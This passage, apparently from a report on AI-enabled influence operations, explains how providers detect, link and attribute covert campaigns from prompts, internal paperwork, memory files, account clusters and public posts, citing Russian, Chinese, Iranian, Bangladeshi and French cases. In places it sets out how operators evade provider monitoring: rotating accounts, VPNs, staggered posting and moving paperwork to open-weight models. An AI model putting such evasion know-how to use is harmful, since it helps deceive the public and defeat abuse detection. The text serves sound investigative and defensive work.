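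A contractor with links to Russia used Claude to turn material from Telegram channels into articles for Sputnik's Latin American readers. The contractor also supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel, which made Kremlin-aligned narratives look like local commentary. At a Russian state-owned outlet, an employee used Claude to write headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts from Russian newswires and from material by the Defence Ministry and the foreign intelligence service. Some of this work aired at least once.

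Most of these requests probably looked routine. Sub-editors regularly translate polls and shorten headlines, and a reviewer who applied the five steps to such a request might find no constraint worth questioning. The broadcast work may not have been covert, if the channel aired it under its own name. The Moldovan and Latin American work misled people mainly because outlets that seemed independent carried the same claims after Claude had finished.

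To see that, an investigator has to find the published articles, and Anthropic found only some of them. It matched one of Claude's texts exactly to a post by Sputnik Africa on X, and another to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. It could not tell what share of the outlets' work had passed through Claude.

### Sparing a favoured leader

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign whose operators wanted political cartoons about American trade policy. They specified that the cartoons should show only President Donald Trump, with no imagery of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. Like the operators of Data Center Bandwagon, they were probably in China and wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese.

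Taken alone, an instruction to leave Xi and China out of a cartoon is hardly better evidence of concealment than a wish to lose a Russian accent. The most obvious explanation is that the omission would help hide a Chinese interest by making the cartoon pass more easily for American satire. But an American cartoonist angry about the price of imports might also ask a model for a cartoon with only Trump in it, because the tariffs are Trump's. Someone who works for the Chinese state might leave Xi out because mocking him can be dangerous in China. In that case, the instruction would reflect the operator's fear of superiors more than a plan to fool Americans.

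The users revealed more in other requests. One called the social media accounts it ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with criticism or abuse, and told ChatGPT to generate content that would benefit China. This is much stronger evidence than the cartoon brief because it describes the accounts themselves, and the user had no apparent reason to invent it. It doesn't identify a sponsor, though, since a marketing firm might use the same phrase for accounts it hires out to a soft-drink brand.

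Some prompts asked for risk assessments about protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, and used terms typical of people in China's public security system. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were probably supporting activities in line with the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but it could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

Besides cartoons, the operators requested short comments in English about rare earths, 5G and American attempts to dominate technology, as well as large batches in Chinese that attacked the US and Israel, repeated antisemitic claims or harassed dissidents. They often specified a number of comments, a character limit and a colloquial tone. Together, these constraints suggest that the comments were meant for social media, though none of them hides anything. The operators also requested text in Italian, Japanese and the traditional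 Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

OpenAI found some of the comments and cartoons on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake. Those accounts interacted with a second group, whose supposed owners falsely complained that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. Accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other, which helped persuade OpenAI that the two groups belonged to one network. None of the complaints appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so investigators could not have found them through prompts.

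OpenAI is the target of the complaints, so it has an interest in how people see them. But X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the shared post, and to have done so without relying on OpenAI's assessment. Most of the campaign's posts drew little or no visible response, and OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale.

### Two nearly identical requests

Suppose that the bay has a fishing association, and that its press officer sends a model this request:

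> Write ten comments against the undersea cable for **our members** to post on the town's Facebook page this week. Write as people who fish the bay. Keep them chatty, vary the wording and leave out the **association's** name, because **members will sign with their own**.

On the same day, someone at the marketing agency sends this one, with the differences again in bold:

> Write ten comments against the undersea cable for **our accounts** to post on the town's Facebook page this week. Write as people who fish the bay. Keep them chatty, vary the wording and leave out the **client's** name, because **nobody should connect them to us**.

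The task and most of the constraints are the same in both cases. The chatty tone hides nothing. Varying the wording makes it harder in both cases to notice that one person drafted all ten comments. The townspeople might think a little less of the fishermen's comments if they knew about the press officer, but they would still be hearing from ten people who fish the bay and were willing to sign. If there are no such people, the comments are not evidence of local opinion.

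Of the words that differ, "accounts" is only mildly suspicious, because social media managers use it constantly and the ten accounts could belong to real fishermen. "Client's" shows only that somebody is paying. The reason at the end of the agency's request matters most, because it states what the public must not find out. A reviewer with time for only one of the two requests should choose the agency's.

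But the reviewer could still be wrong about both. The agency's client might be the fishing association, which has hired professionals to help its members write. In that case, "nobody should connect them to us" may only mean that the agency wants to stay in the background, as agencies usually do. The press officer's association might be a front with no members that the gas ministry set up last month. Neither prompt contains enough information to rule these possibilities out.

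The agency could also make its request look harmless by deleting its reason for leaving out a name. The model can follow the instruction without the reason, so the comments would be much the same. The agency could even send the press officer's version word for word.

The association's public record would help settle the matter, especially if it has held meetings in the town for twenty years. The Facebook accounts would help too if their owners had been posting about boats and grandchildren long before anyone proposed a cable. The provider may also find an answer in the user's other requests. If the press officer had asked the day before for ten fishermen's names and a life story for each, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt that the members exist.

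## Reading the plans, reports and operating files users supply

The marketing agency can ask a model for comments about the cable without revealing their purpose, but its own staff need to know it. Someone has to tell a new employee who the twelve residents are, and someone has to convince the ministry that its money is well spent. If the staff use a model for this paperwork, the provider may learn more from it than from the comments or the requests for them. The comments are meant to fool their readers, but colleagues and clients can't do their jobs unless the paperwork is fairly frank.

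Operators have asked ChatGPT for help with work documents. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their posting for their bosses, and another Chinese operation that used it for marketing materials. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people behind Data Center Bandwagon also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

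In the cable case, the paperwork might contain lines like these:

| What the agency uploads | A line in it | What the line is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Progress report | "Our residents left 214 comments this week, up from 160" | Coordination, since one office counts twelve people's comments as its own work |
| Staff list | "Residents 1 to 6: Ana. Residents 7 to 12: Tomas, on trial until June" | Chain of command, and two people behind twelve names |
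| Manual for new staff | "The residents have never heard of our client" | Knowledge of the deception |
| Proposal to the ministry | "Goal: the council votes no by autumn" | Purpose |
| Code | A timer that stops the twelve accounts posting in the same minute | Coordination, and probably an effort to avoid detection |
| Memory file | "Resident 4 told the group her husband died. Stay consistent" | A persona that somebody maintains over time |

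Software trained to flag propaganda would probably let all six through.

### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that investigators understood mainly through its paperwork. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark". The operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics there, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny, they mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. Antoniuk reports that the exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

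The internal reports described the Social Research Center, the Latin American think tank whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. It presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the Russians probably controlled the centre, rather than merely watching it or working for it, because they had discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire.

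In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) reports that the operatives used the false name Mia Clark to hire the researchers, pay them and direct their work. Setting the staff's pay suggests control of the think tank, because a donor or a spy might know about its research plans and office quarrels but wouldn't normally decide what it pays people. Decisions about hiring and firing are better evidence than wages, since a payroll contractor might handle wages without controlling anything. The false name is further evidence, because contractors don't usually recruit people under an invented identity.

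OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, and a reviewer could have read them all without learning that Russians were in charge. The prompts the researchers wrote, if they used a model at all, would not have helped either, because the researchers were doing honest work. Only their managers' paperwork showed the deception. The supposed think tank in OpenAI's August case was easier to detect from outside, because anyone could look up the academic writing it had copied.

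It is less obvious why Russian operatives would pay for honest research on the Indian diaspora. They may have wanted the centre to build a good reputation that they could use later. Records of who ran the centre are good evidence of a hidden chain of command, but they don't necessarily show what the centre was for.

The operators also reported successes to their superior. They said that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites an article in the Peruvian outlet Extra about one such event at a school. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the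 European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. The politician's reaction was the main reason OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found.

The press coverage confirms that a school held an event and that a politician reacted, but not that Russians sent the email. The same operators took credit for other events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". A copy of the email from a school's inbox would be much better evidence. If a teacher came up with the event independently, OpenAI would need another reason to put the operation in Category Five.

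There is less doubt about some of the fakes. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The government denied the claim. The operators also made a recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. Where ChatGPT wrote the script for a recording, OpenAI can compare the two without relying on the operators' claims about what they achieved.

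The boasting also makes it harder to tell who employed the operators. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is an influence network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators also claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology, including graffiti in Buenos Aires and a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. If the claims were true, the operators probably belonged to Politology or worked closely with it. If they were false, the operators were claiming a rival's successes to impress their boss, which would also explain why they asked about Politology so often. OpenAI could not tell whether one organisation was behind both operations.

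Lautman mentions invoices, reported in July by the investigators of All Eyes on Wagner, which show that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. The investigators did not establish whether any of those accounts belonged to Dark Clark, but OpenAI could presumably find out by comparing the payment records.

### Bogus Bylines

OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation in the same report and called it "Bogus Bylines". Its operators had ChatGPT polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They then had it draft emails offering the articles to editors, in the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. One of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook. According to NPR, NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake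 authors in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that has since taken down their author pages.

The pitch emails are better evidence than the articles, because in each one the sender tells a particular editor who the writer is. The articles could be sincere, since plenty of people criticise American policy towards Iran, and a freelancer with shaky English might ask a model to polish one. The pitches could also have innocent explanations. An exile might use a pen name with the editor's knowledge, though the emails should then show that the editor knew. A literary agent might draft pitches for seven real writers. The provider therefore still has to show that the seven writers don't exist, but that is easier than showing that an opinion is insincere.

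The operators also drafted internal reports, but OpenAI could not tell from them who was in charge. It thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's campaign for hire, but it could not identify the firm or a client. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four on the Breakout Scale and the operators' batches of social media comments, which drew little response, Category Two.

Unlike the Russians, the Iranians depended on the model for the material they published. Darren Linvill of Clemson told NPR that AI had helped them write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. They could easily have stopped using ChatGPT for their reports, but doing without it for the articles and pitches would have been harder.

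### A refused plan and a status report

The user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help against a Japanese politician supplied a plan and, about two weeks later, a report on how it was going. OpenAI describes the sequence in its February report. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help design a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts:

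1. Post and amplify negative comments about her.
2. Attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents.
3. Stir up anger about the cost of living.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Turn attention from China to American tariffs.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what the user called "cyber special operations". The report described a campaign against Takaichi that included the first five parts of the plan but not the sixth. It also listed hashtags the operators had launched, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

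OpenAI then searched for the hashtag and found a small number of posts using it, dating from late October onwards, on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, an art-sharing site. The hashtag appeared alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farmers. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models. A reviewer who read only ChatGPT's output would have seen a refusal and an edited status report, and the report would also have revealed the campaign. In this case, whether a text was an internal document or material for the public matters more than whether it was an instruction or an output.

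The user set out five of the campaign's themes before it appeared, then named its obscure hashtag in a report. Many of the accounts that posted the hashtag dated from late October. A researcher who studies Chinese propaganda might also write such a report, and anyone hostile to Takaichi could have thought of one or two of the themes, but the combination is much harder to explain innocently.

Some of the user's accurate claims are weaker evidence because they were already public when the user made them. For example, the user described how operators had spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Such a rumour did circulate in August 2023, but Voice of America's Chinese service had already reported on it that October, so the user could have read about it.

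In another case, OpenAI could confirm the result but not the cause. The user claimed that operators had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then reported the critic's replies thousands of times to get the account restricted. X had restricted the account by late November 2025, but only X would know whether the false reports were the reason. OpenAI also could not check the claim that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

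The user's documents implied that hundreds of people worked on these operations across China, including 300 in the user's own province. One update counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. This low engagement figure is more believable than most of the others, because someone trying to impress a superior would be unlikely to make up such a poor result.

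### Manuals, job titles and letterheads

Three accounts that Anthropic groups as GTG-34001 show how much people will tell a model about their employer. The users worked in or for three Iranian state propaganda institutions:

- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which has cultural attachés abroad;
- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad, as well as the Manjanegh content factory;
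- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

Because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, the users registered with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. But they then repeatedly told Claude their location, institution and job, perhaps because a model can usually write a more suitable plan when told the user's job. Some of their documents also had the institution's name in the footer.

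A footer is easy to copy, and an opponent of the Iranian government could claim to work for the ICCO. Anthropic therefore used public information to confirm the roles of the Mashhad leaders. It linked the Bina account to a director-level official through public sources and technical records of the account's use.

The users had Claude write campaign plans and operating manuals, including systems of personas and schedules for amplifying posts. A manual is good evidence of purpose because it has to explain the work to people new to it. The ICCO user wrote that the role of cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The users also had Claude make posts look as if foreign writers or independent news outlets had produced them, and hashtag campaigns look as if ordinary citizens had started them. The quotation alone could describe ordinary cultural diplomacy, such as paying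 for a film festival, but that work doesn't require disguising who is behind a post or campaign.

Some of the other work was not necessarily deceptive. The ICCO user produced plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader, which a culture ministry might draw up openly. The Bina user wrote messages in the voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which was speechwriting if the spokesperson approved them. But the same operation also attributed false claims to real American research institutions, including RAND and Brookings, and that has no similar innocent explanation. A reviewer who knows that an account belongs to a state propaganda office still has to separate its covert work from its public work.

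### Code and automated decisions

Account-management code is often ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places modifying code, translating texts and creating websites in a "gray zone" because the same request can be innocent or abusive depending on its context. The operators of Data Center Bandwagon asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, but a bakery chain with a few social media accounts might want the same thing.

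The code for the Malaysian campaign with the unverified dashboards was less ambiguous. An Istanbul technology company sold access to the platform behind the campaign, which controlled more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. The software spent time making each account look real before the operators used it, and it let them set how many artificial views each target would receive. Someone requested a million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. Engineers who simulate heavy traffic to test their own websites have no reason to send it to a politician's profile on X.

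A suggestive file name is weak evidence of deception. In Bangladesh, an operator who produced invented stories supporting the Awami League party used a program called "fake_news_3.py", but a student building a fake-news detector could easily choose the same name. The operator's comment that "no one knows the news is fake" is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the operator knew they were deceiving the audience and was counting on it.

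Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a case of influence-as-a-service, in which a private operator sells covert influence to paying clients. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political persona. Claude wrote some of their replies and also decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post. A like has no wording for researchers to analyse, and even a provider that reads the model's answer may find only the decision. The persona descriptions and the political aims behind them explain why it was made.

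Those descriptions showed that the accounts worked together. The operator also kept a separate set of political narratives for each client. Sincere activists may run several accounts, but they don't usually change their political message to suit a client. The narratives resembled those of state campaigns, though Anthropic could not confirm that a state was involved.

An academic experiment could look much like the commercial operation from the provider's side. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a language model play many channels in their simulated Telegram, and Olejnik had models argue as eight political personas. The commercial operation differs because its accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though none of its content went viral. The operator seemed to prefer long-term contact and mostly moderate opinions, which would have made the accounts less conspicuous to those users.

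### Memory that several agents share

Operators increasingly divide their work among AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In the network that impersonated an Iranian activist, which Anthropic calls GTG-84006 and links to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), the agents shared a memory. A shared memory lets one agent chat as a persona while another plans the week's posts from the same notes.

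A file shared across sessions connects them when they might otherwise look unrelated. It is better evidence of coordination than two similar prompts, because strangers often ask for similar things but rarely have the same private notes.

But the user may not have written the notes, because some software has the model summarise earlier sessions and save the summary. If the agency's memory file contained the line "Never reveal that the residents work for us", an employee might have typed it, or the model might have inferred it from a vaguer request, so that its earlier output became an instruction. Investigators should look for the original message before they quote such a line as proof of what the user intended. A doctrine file that the user keeps loading, as the operator behind the UAE-linked "Deadshot" persona did, is safer evidence because the user has chosen to keep using it, whoever drafted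 it.

### Boasts, sales pitches and other people's documents

Exaggeration in a progress report weakens claims about a campaign's impact more than it weakens evidence of intent. Suppose an agency tells a ministry that the fishermen it invented persuaded 5,000 people in a town. The number may be worthless, but the agency has still admitted inventing the fishermen. The exception is a report on a campaign that never took place, because then the agency deceived only the ministry.

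Proposals need even more caution. In OpenAI's February report, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, asked ChatGPT to edit what appeared to be a proposal for an election interference team in Africa. The team would build a network of local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious of the user's projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not find any matching activity on the ground. The proposal shows what somebody was prepared to sell, but there may never have been a buyer.

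A user who supplies a genuine document may also have no part in the operation it describes. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories and its partners published an investigation of Politology based on leaked internal documents. A reporter on such a project might well paste a Russian progress report into a chatbot for translation. The provider would then see real wages, operations and a chain of command, even though the user was a journalist. Banning the account would be a serious mistake, and even reading its conversations might expose a confidential source.

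The best clue to whether a user is running an operation is often what they want done with the document. A reporter is likely to ask what an abbreviation means or who is mentioned on page four. An operator asks the model to make last month's results sound better, corrects a figure from memory and returns a month later with new ones. A novelist might make similar requests, since novelists also revise and may need a convincing payroll for a fictional troll farm. But if hashtags planned in the document start appearing on X two weeks later, that is strong evidence that the operation is real.

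### Which operators this catches

The Russians behind Dark Clark used AI to save themselves work, and NPR quotes Linvill's view that this "helped get them caught". If they had written their own memos, OpenAI would have had only a few fake documents and scripts and some questions about Politology. It might still have banned the accounts, but it probably would not have learned that a research centre on the other side of the world belonged to the same people.

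Operators can easily avoid this mistake by using an open-weight model for their paperwork. The Chinese user claimed that colleagues had already experimented with two, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and either could have edited a status report without an American company seeing it. The writing may be clumsier, but the operator loses very little, because a superior will forgive a clumsy sentence more readily than an editor or a suspicious stranger will.

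Internal documents are therefore excellent evidence when a provider has them, but their absence does little to show that a user is innocent. They also make careless operators look more typical than they are, because the cases with the most paperwork produce the most detailed published accounts. News outlets reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had read Chinese operators' performance reviews, yet more than a year later the operators of Dark Clark were still using ChatGPT to write to their boss. Operators may be slow to learn, or those who learned may have stopped appearing in OpenAI's reports.

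## Linking prompts to accounts and confirming the network

Suppose that Ana and Tomas, who write for the marketing agency's twelve residents, never show a model any paperwork. Ana uses one account to ask for comments about the cable, and Tomas uses another to ask for a short biography of a retired harbour pilot. A reviewer who saw both requests might not guess that they came from the same office. To connect them, investigators have to check the rest of each account, then other accounts, and finally the public internet, where the comments and the pilot's biography may have appeared.

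### From the first flag to a ban

Investigations of this kind go through roughly six stages, though investigators may return to an earlier one when they find something new.

Anthropic has trained its systems to detect the signals people produce when they plan a campaign, choose its targets and write its material. Its internal detections led it to the Malaysian election platform and to the accounts that worked for Russian state media. Other cases began with tips from outside. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to activity in Kenya, and All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to the radio operation in the Central African Republic.

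Investigators next look at the account's other requests. Ana would look more suspicious if she had spent a month asking for comments about undersea cables, and less so if she had drafted three chapters of a novel. It is hard to decide how much of this history a person should read, because most of it may be unrelated to the suspicion.

**Linked accounts.** Ana and Tomas may have paid with the same card, uploaded the same list of residents or pasted in a template with the same spelling mistake. Software can search a very large number of accounts for such matches. Investigators then have to work out whether a match comes from one operator, two colleagues or two strangers who copied the template from the same website. They treat several accounts as an account cluster if they conclude that the accounts have the same operator or serve the same operation.

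Investigators search public posts for sentences, images and hashtags that the model produced. If a long comment appears on Facebook word for word, the user almost certainly posted it or passed it to someone who did. Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence that the user is innocent, since they may have rewritten the comment or posted it in a private group.

Investigators attributing a network may conclude that several accounts have one operator, that the operator is in Russia, that the operator works for a particular firm, or that a particular client paid the firm. Each claim needs its own evidence, and confidence in one does not carry over to the next. Reports also differ in how strongly they word such claims. In its August case, OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, without giving a percentage. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes another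 Russian campaign as "consistent with" the work of a marketing company, which is a weaker claim because the same activity could also fit other explanations.

Anthropic bans the accounts and shares indicators, such as domain names and social media handles, that other companies can search for. It also uses what it has learned about the operators' behaviour to build new detections, which are likely to work best on operators who return and behave as they did before.

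Providers disclose little about which of these stages they automate. Anthropic says its systems detect signals and its investigators trace networks, but its description of its method doesn't include how many flags a person reads or who makes the final decision to ban. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) is a little clearer about how a social media company divides the work. Experts look for new kinds of behaviour, and automated detection helps keep bad actors off the platform. AI providers may divide the work similarly. Software can compare templates and search for copied text, but deciding that a ministry is behind them takes judgement about evidence that may never have come up before.

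### Ordinary behaviour as a signal

Most of the signals investigators use to connect accounts are common behaviors. Each signal below appeared in a real operation.

| Signal | Where it appeared | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in one language for readers of another | Russian prompts for English posts about a think tank | An exporter writes adverts for foreign customers |
| Access from a blocked country | Iranian propaganda officials using VPNs | A student in Tehran wants help with an essay |
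| Fixed batches | Exactly 50 tweets at a time in Kenya | A shop plans its posts for the season |
| Reused templates | The same Kenyan instructions in several sessions | An employee follows the company's house style |
| Rotating accounts | One operator with 29 accounts in Bangladesh | Someone has run out of free messages |
| An automated pipeline | Software that sent articles to fake news sites | A retailer turns product data into web pages |
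| Shared infrastructure | About 70 sites behind one deployment | A web designer hosts all of a client's sites together |

Access from a blocked country is a poor sign of a covert operation. Because providers block Russia and Iran, anyone there who wants to use ChatGPT or Claude has to hide their location, even if they have nothing else to hide. Location can also point to the wrong country. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that originated in France and Spain but had links to freelancers, who were probably working for Russians trying to obscure the network's origin.

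A shared template is better evidence that pieces of work are connected than of their purpose. The Kenyan user reused the political template word for word for retail brands, and turned one promotion into ordinary-looking tweets with a link in every fifth post. A search for the template would find both the tweets about electricity prices and the ones about shopping. It might also link users who don't know each other. For example, Anthropic found an operator who was building a course to teach a workflow, and the students might all end up with the same prompts.

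Shared infrastructure has a similar weakness as evidence, since one supplier can have many customers. Meta found that Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, had outsourced work to the same contractor as ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state. Sharing a contractor would not by itself prove that the two were working together, but the US Justice Department had already connected ANO Dialog to Doppelganger's early infrastructure.

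The person using an account may not be its owner. In one hacking case reported by Anthropic, an attacker spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, a code that lets software call an AI model at the owner's expense. In another, fraudsters offered discounted access to Claude and collected the login details of everyone who signed up. If an influence operator used stolen access like this, the payment records would lead to the victim.

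Careful operators can avoid leaving technical links between accounts. The accounts in the network that impersonated an Iranian activist did not share infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination. Anthropic linked them to the Mojahedin because it found the same playbook in every workspace and repeated references to the group's leaders, and because at least four of the people involved worked for official media of the group's political front. It could not verify how much central control there was.

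Several signals together are more informative than any one of them because their innocent causes seldom coincide. The student in Tehran needs a VPN but has no use for fifty comments in the voices of American nurses, and a social media manager might want the comments but would not normally need 29 accounts. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for someone who does all three.

Investigators should not count several signals as separate evidence of an influence operation when one innocent explanation accounts for them all. A furniture exporter in Russia might connect through a VPN, write prompts in Russian for English adverts, and send them in batches from a template. The furniture business explains all four signals. When a new signal appears, it helps to ask whether it would already be expected under the best innocent explanation. If the adverts later appear as comments from invented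 customers, selling furniture no longer explains everything, though the exporter is still more likely to be faking reviews than interfering in an election.

### One operator with 29 accounts

A single operator in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts to promote the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. Anthropic calls this case GTG-54006. Each time it ran, the operator's program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is the output of about 100 runs.

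The operator rotated accounts to evade usage limits and detection. If the operator spread the runs evenly, each account handled only three or four of them, and a reviewer who opened one account would have found roughly fifty headlines and ten stories, which is not much for someone who runs a news page.

The fixed batches undid some of that advantage. Many people ask for headlines, but 29 unrelated people would be very unlikely to all ask for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic does not explain how it first connected the accounts, but it lists the output format as an indicator of the operation. It also expects the operator to return and has built detections around this behaviour.

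The batches would not have shown that the news was false, since a small publisher might use the same program to turn real reports into videos. Investigators' evidence of that was the operator's remark that nobody knew the news was fake. The operator also wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand, but many honest tabloids want such stories too.

After Claude wrote a batch, the material went through cloud storage folders and became audio and video. A second script then scheduled uploads to YouTube. The operator wanted to supply a continuous cycle of livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok for rural party supporters who could not read well. Investigators found matching videos on several channels across the three platforms but could not identify the channels that published the whole output.

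Because Claude could not generate images, the operator probably used the image prompts with another company's model. That company may have seen 1,500 image requests but none of the false stories the images illustrated. Anthropic could share an indicator to tell that company what the images were for.

Anthropic traced the work to one operator in one district, but it found no proof that the Awami League directed or funded it. All the stories favoured the party, and some accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. But a loyal supporter, or someone hoping to earn money from the videos, might write such stories on their own initiative. Some stories also suited Indian interests, but Anthropic found no evidence of state involvement.

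### Seventy newsrooms behind one account

GTG-54002, by contrast, used one Claude account to write for about 70 websites, each of which looked like an independent local newsroom but had invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts spread the sites' stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

The prompts required the answer in JSON, a format that software can read easily, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Those constraints suggest that software will publish the result, but many online shops publish text that way too. The political requests were stronger evidence of an influence operation. The operators had Claude rewrite the same news story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences, and add a political angle to stories that had none. A media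 studies teacher might ask for two slanted versions of one story, but would not need to publish them on separate sites under invented bylines.

Anthropic then connected the websites to each other. The operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites on a single deployment (one installation of the software that served them). This deployment tied the sites to one operator account. Most of the fake commenters had also joined X in June and July 2025.

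On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) within three minutes of each other. The timing showed that the articles had a common source, but newspapers that use the same agency report also publish this way, so the evidence of dishonesty was the use of invented journalists. The operators had also adjusted the tone of each article for its region, and numerous X accounts spread the links.

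Timing can sometimes reveal the common source. Domino Theory's *France Identifies Network of Fake News Sites Managed by Chinese State Media* describes 11 websites that the cybersecurity firm Graphika identified in August 2025. The sites presented their articles as original, but their posting schedule matched that of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN to the minute. The posting schedules of the 70 sites matched only each other, so investigators needed other evidence to find their owner. Anthropic traced the 70 sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

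Anthropic writes that the network changed its politics according to who was paying, but no client was confirmed, so this is an inference from the range of views on the sites. The operators also designed the articles to rank higher in search engines, so the sites could have made money from visitors or from selling links. A business like that might also publish opinions from every side.

The best evidence of a paying client concerns the DRC. The network published 318 articles on the country, which typically supported its government's position on mineral deals and Rwanda. During the first few weeks, most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts had ties to the DRC, and its Congolese news page became its most popular. But these articles made up less than 4% of the total. A client may have bought a small part of the network's output, or the agency may have noticed that Congolese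 politics attracted readers. Anthropic found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

### How outsiders support or correct the inference

Much of the material for the radio station in the Central African Republic looked as though an ordinary local journalist had written it, but All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. Its investigators also independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. This helped Anthropic assess that the Russian speaker giving Claude instructions was the local media coordinator for Politology, the influence network that also appeared in the Dark Clark case.

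Tips between AI companies are useful because an operator can use several models. OpenAI found that the people behind "Stop News" had returned about a year after it first exposed them. They were also making videos with other companies' tools, so no single provider could see all of their work. The tip about Kenya also concerned people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban, and it led Anthropic to an account on its own platform.

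A tip can also spread a mistake, because a company that has just heard about a Russian operation may be too ready to see one in its own records. It should look for evidence that the first company could not have had. In the Kenya case, Anthropic found one of its own users asking for posts that looked spontaneous, which was good evidence whether or not OpenAI's suspicions were right.

Outside researchers can provide a similar check if they examine the material themselves. Vanguard reports that analysts at Code for Africa verified a Russian campaign, first uncovered by OpenAI, that placed articles by a fictitious academic, Dr Manuel Godsin, in major African media. Newspapers that only repeat OpenAI's findings add no evidence, however many there are. A resemblance to an older operation is some evidence, but weaker than an independent examination. OpenAI noted that the false complaints about ChatGPT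 data resembled Chinese campaigns against rare-earth companies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had identified. The resemblance makes a Chinese origin more plausible, but anyone who has read about those campaigns could copy them.

A provider can sometimes use its records to correct what outsiders believe. In 2024, an account on X appeared to be a Russian bot running on ChatGPT. The Daily Dot reports that OpenAI considered it a hoax by someone who had probably used no AI and wanted to deceive people about the use of OpenAI's models. Researchers with only the public posts could not have compared them with records of ChatGPT's output.

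### The International Burke Institute

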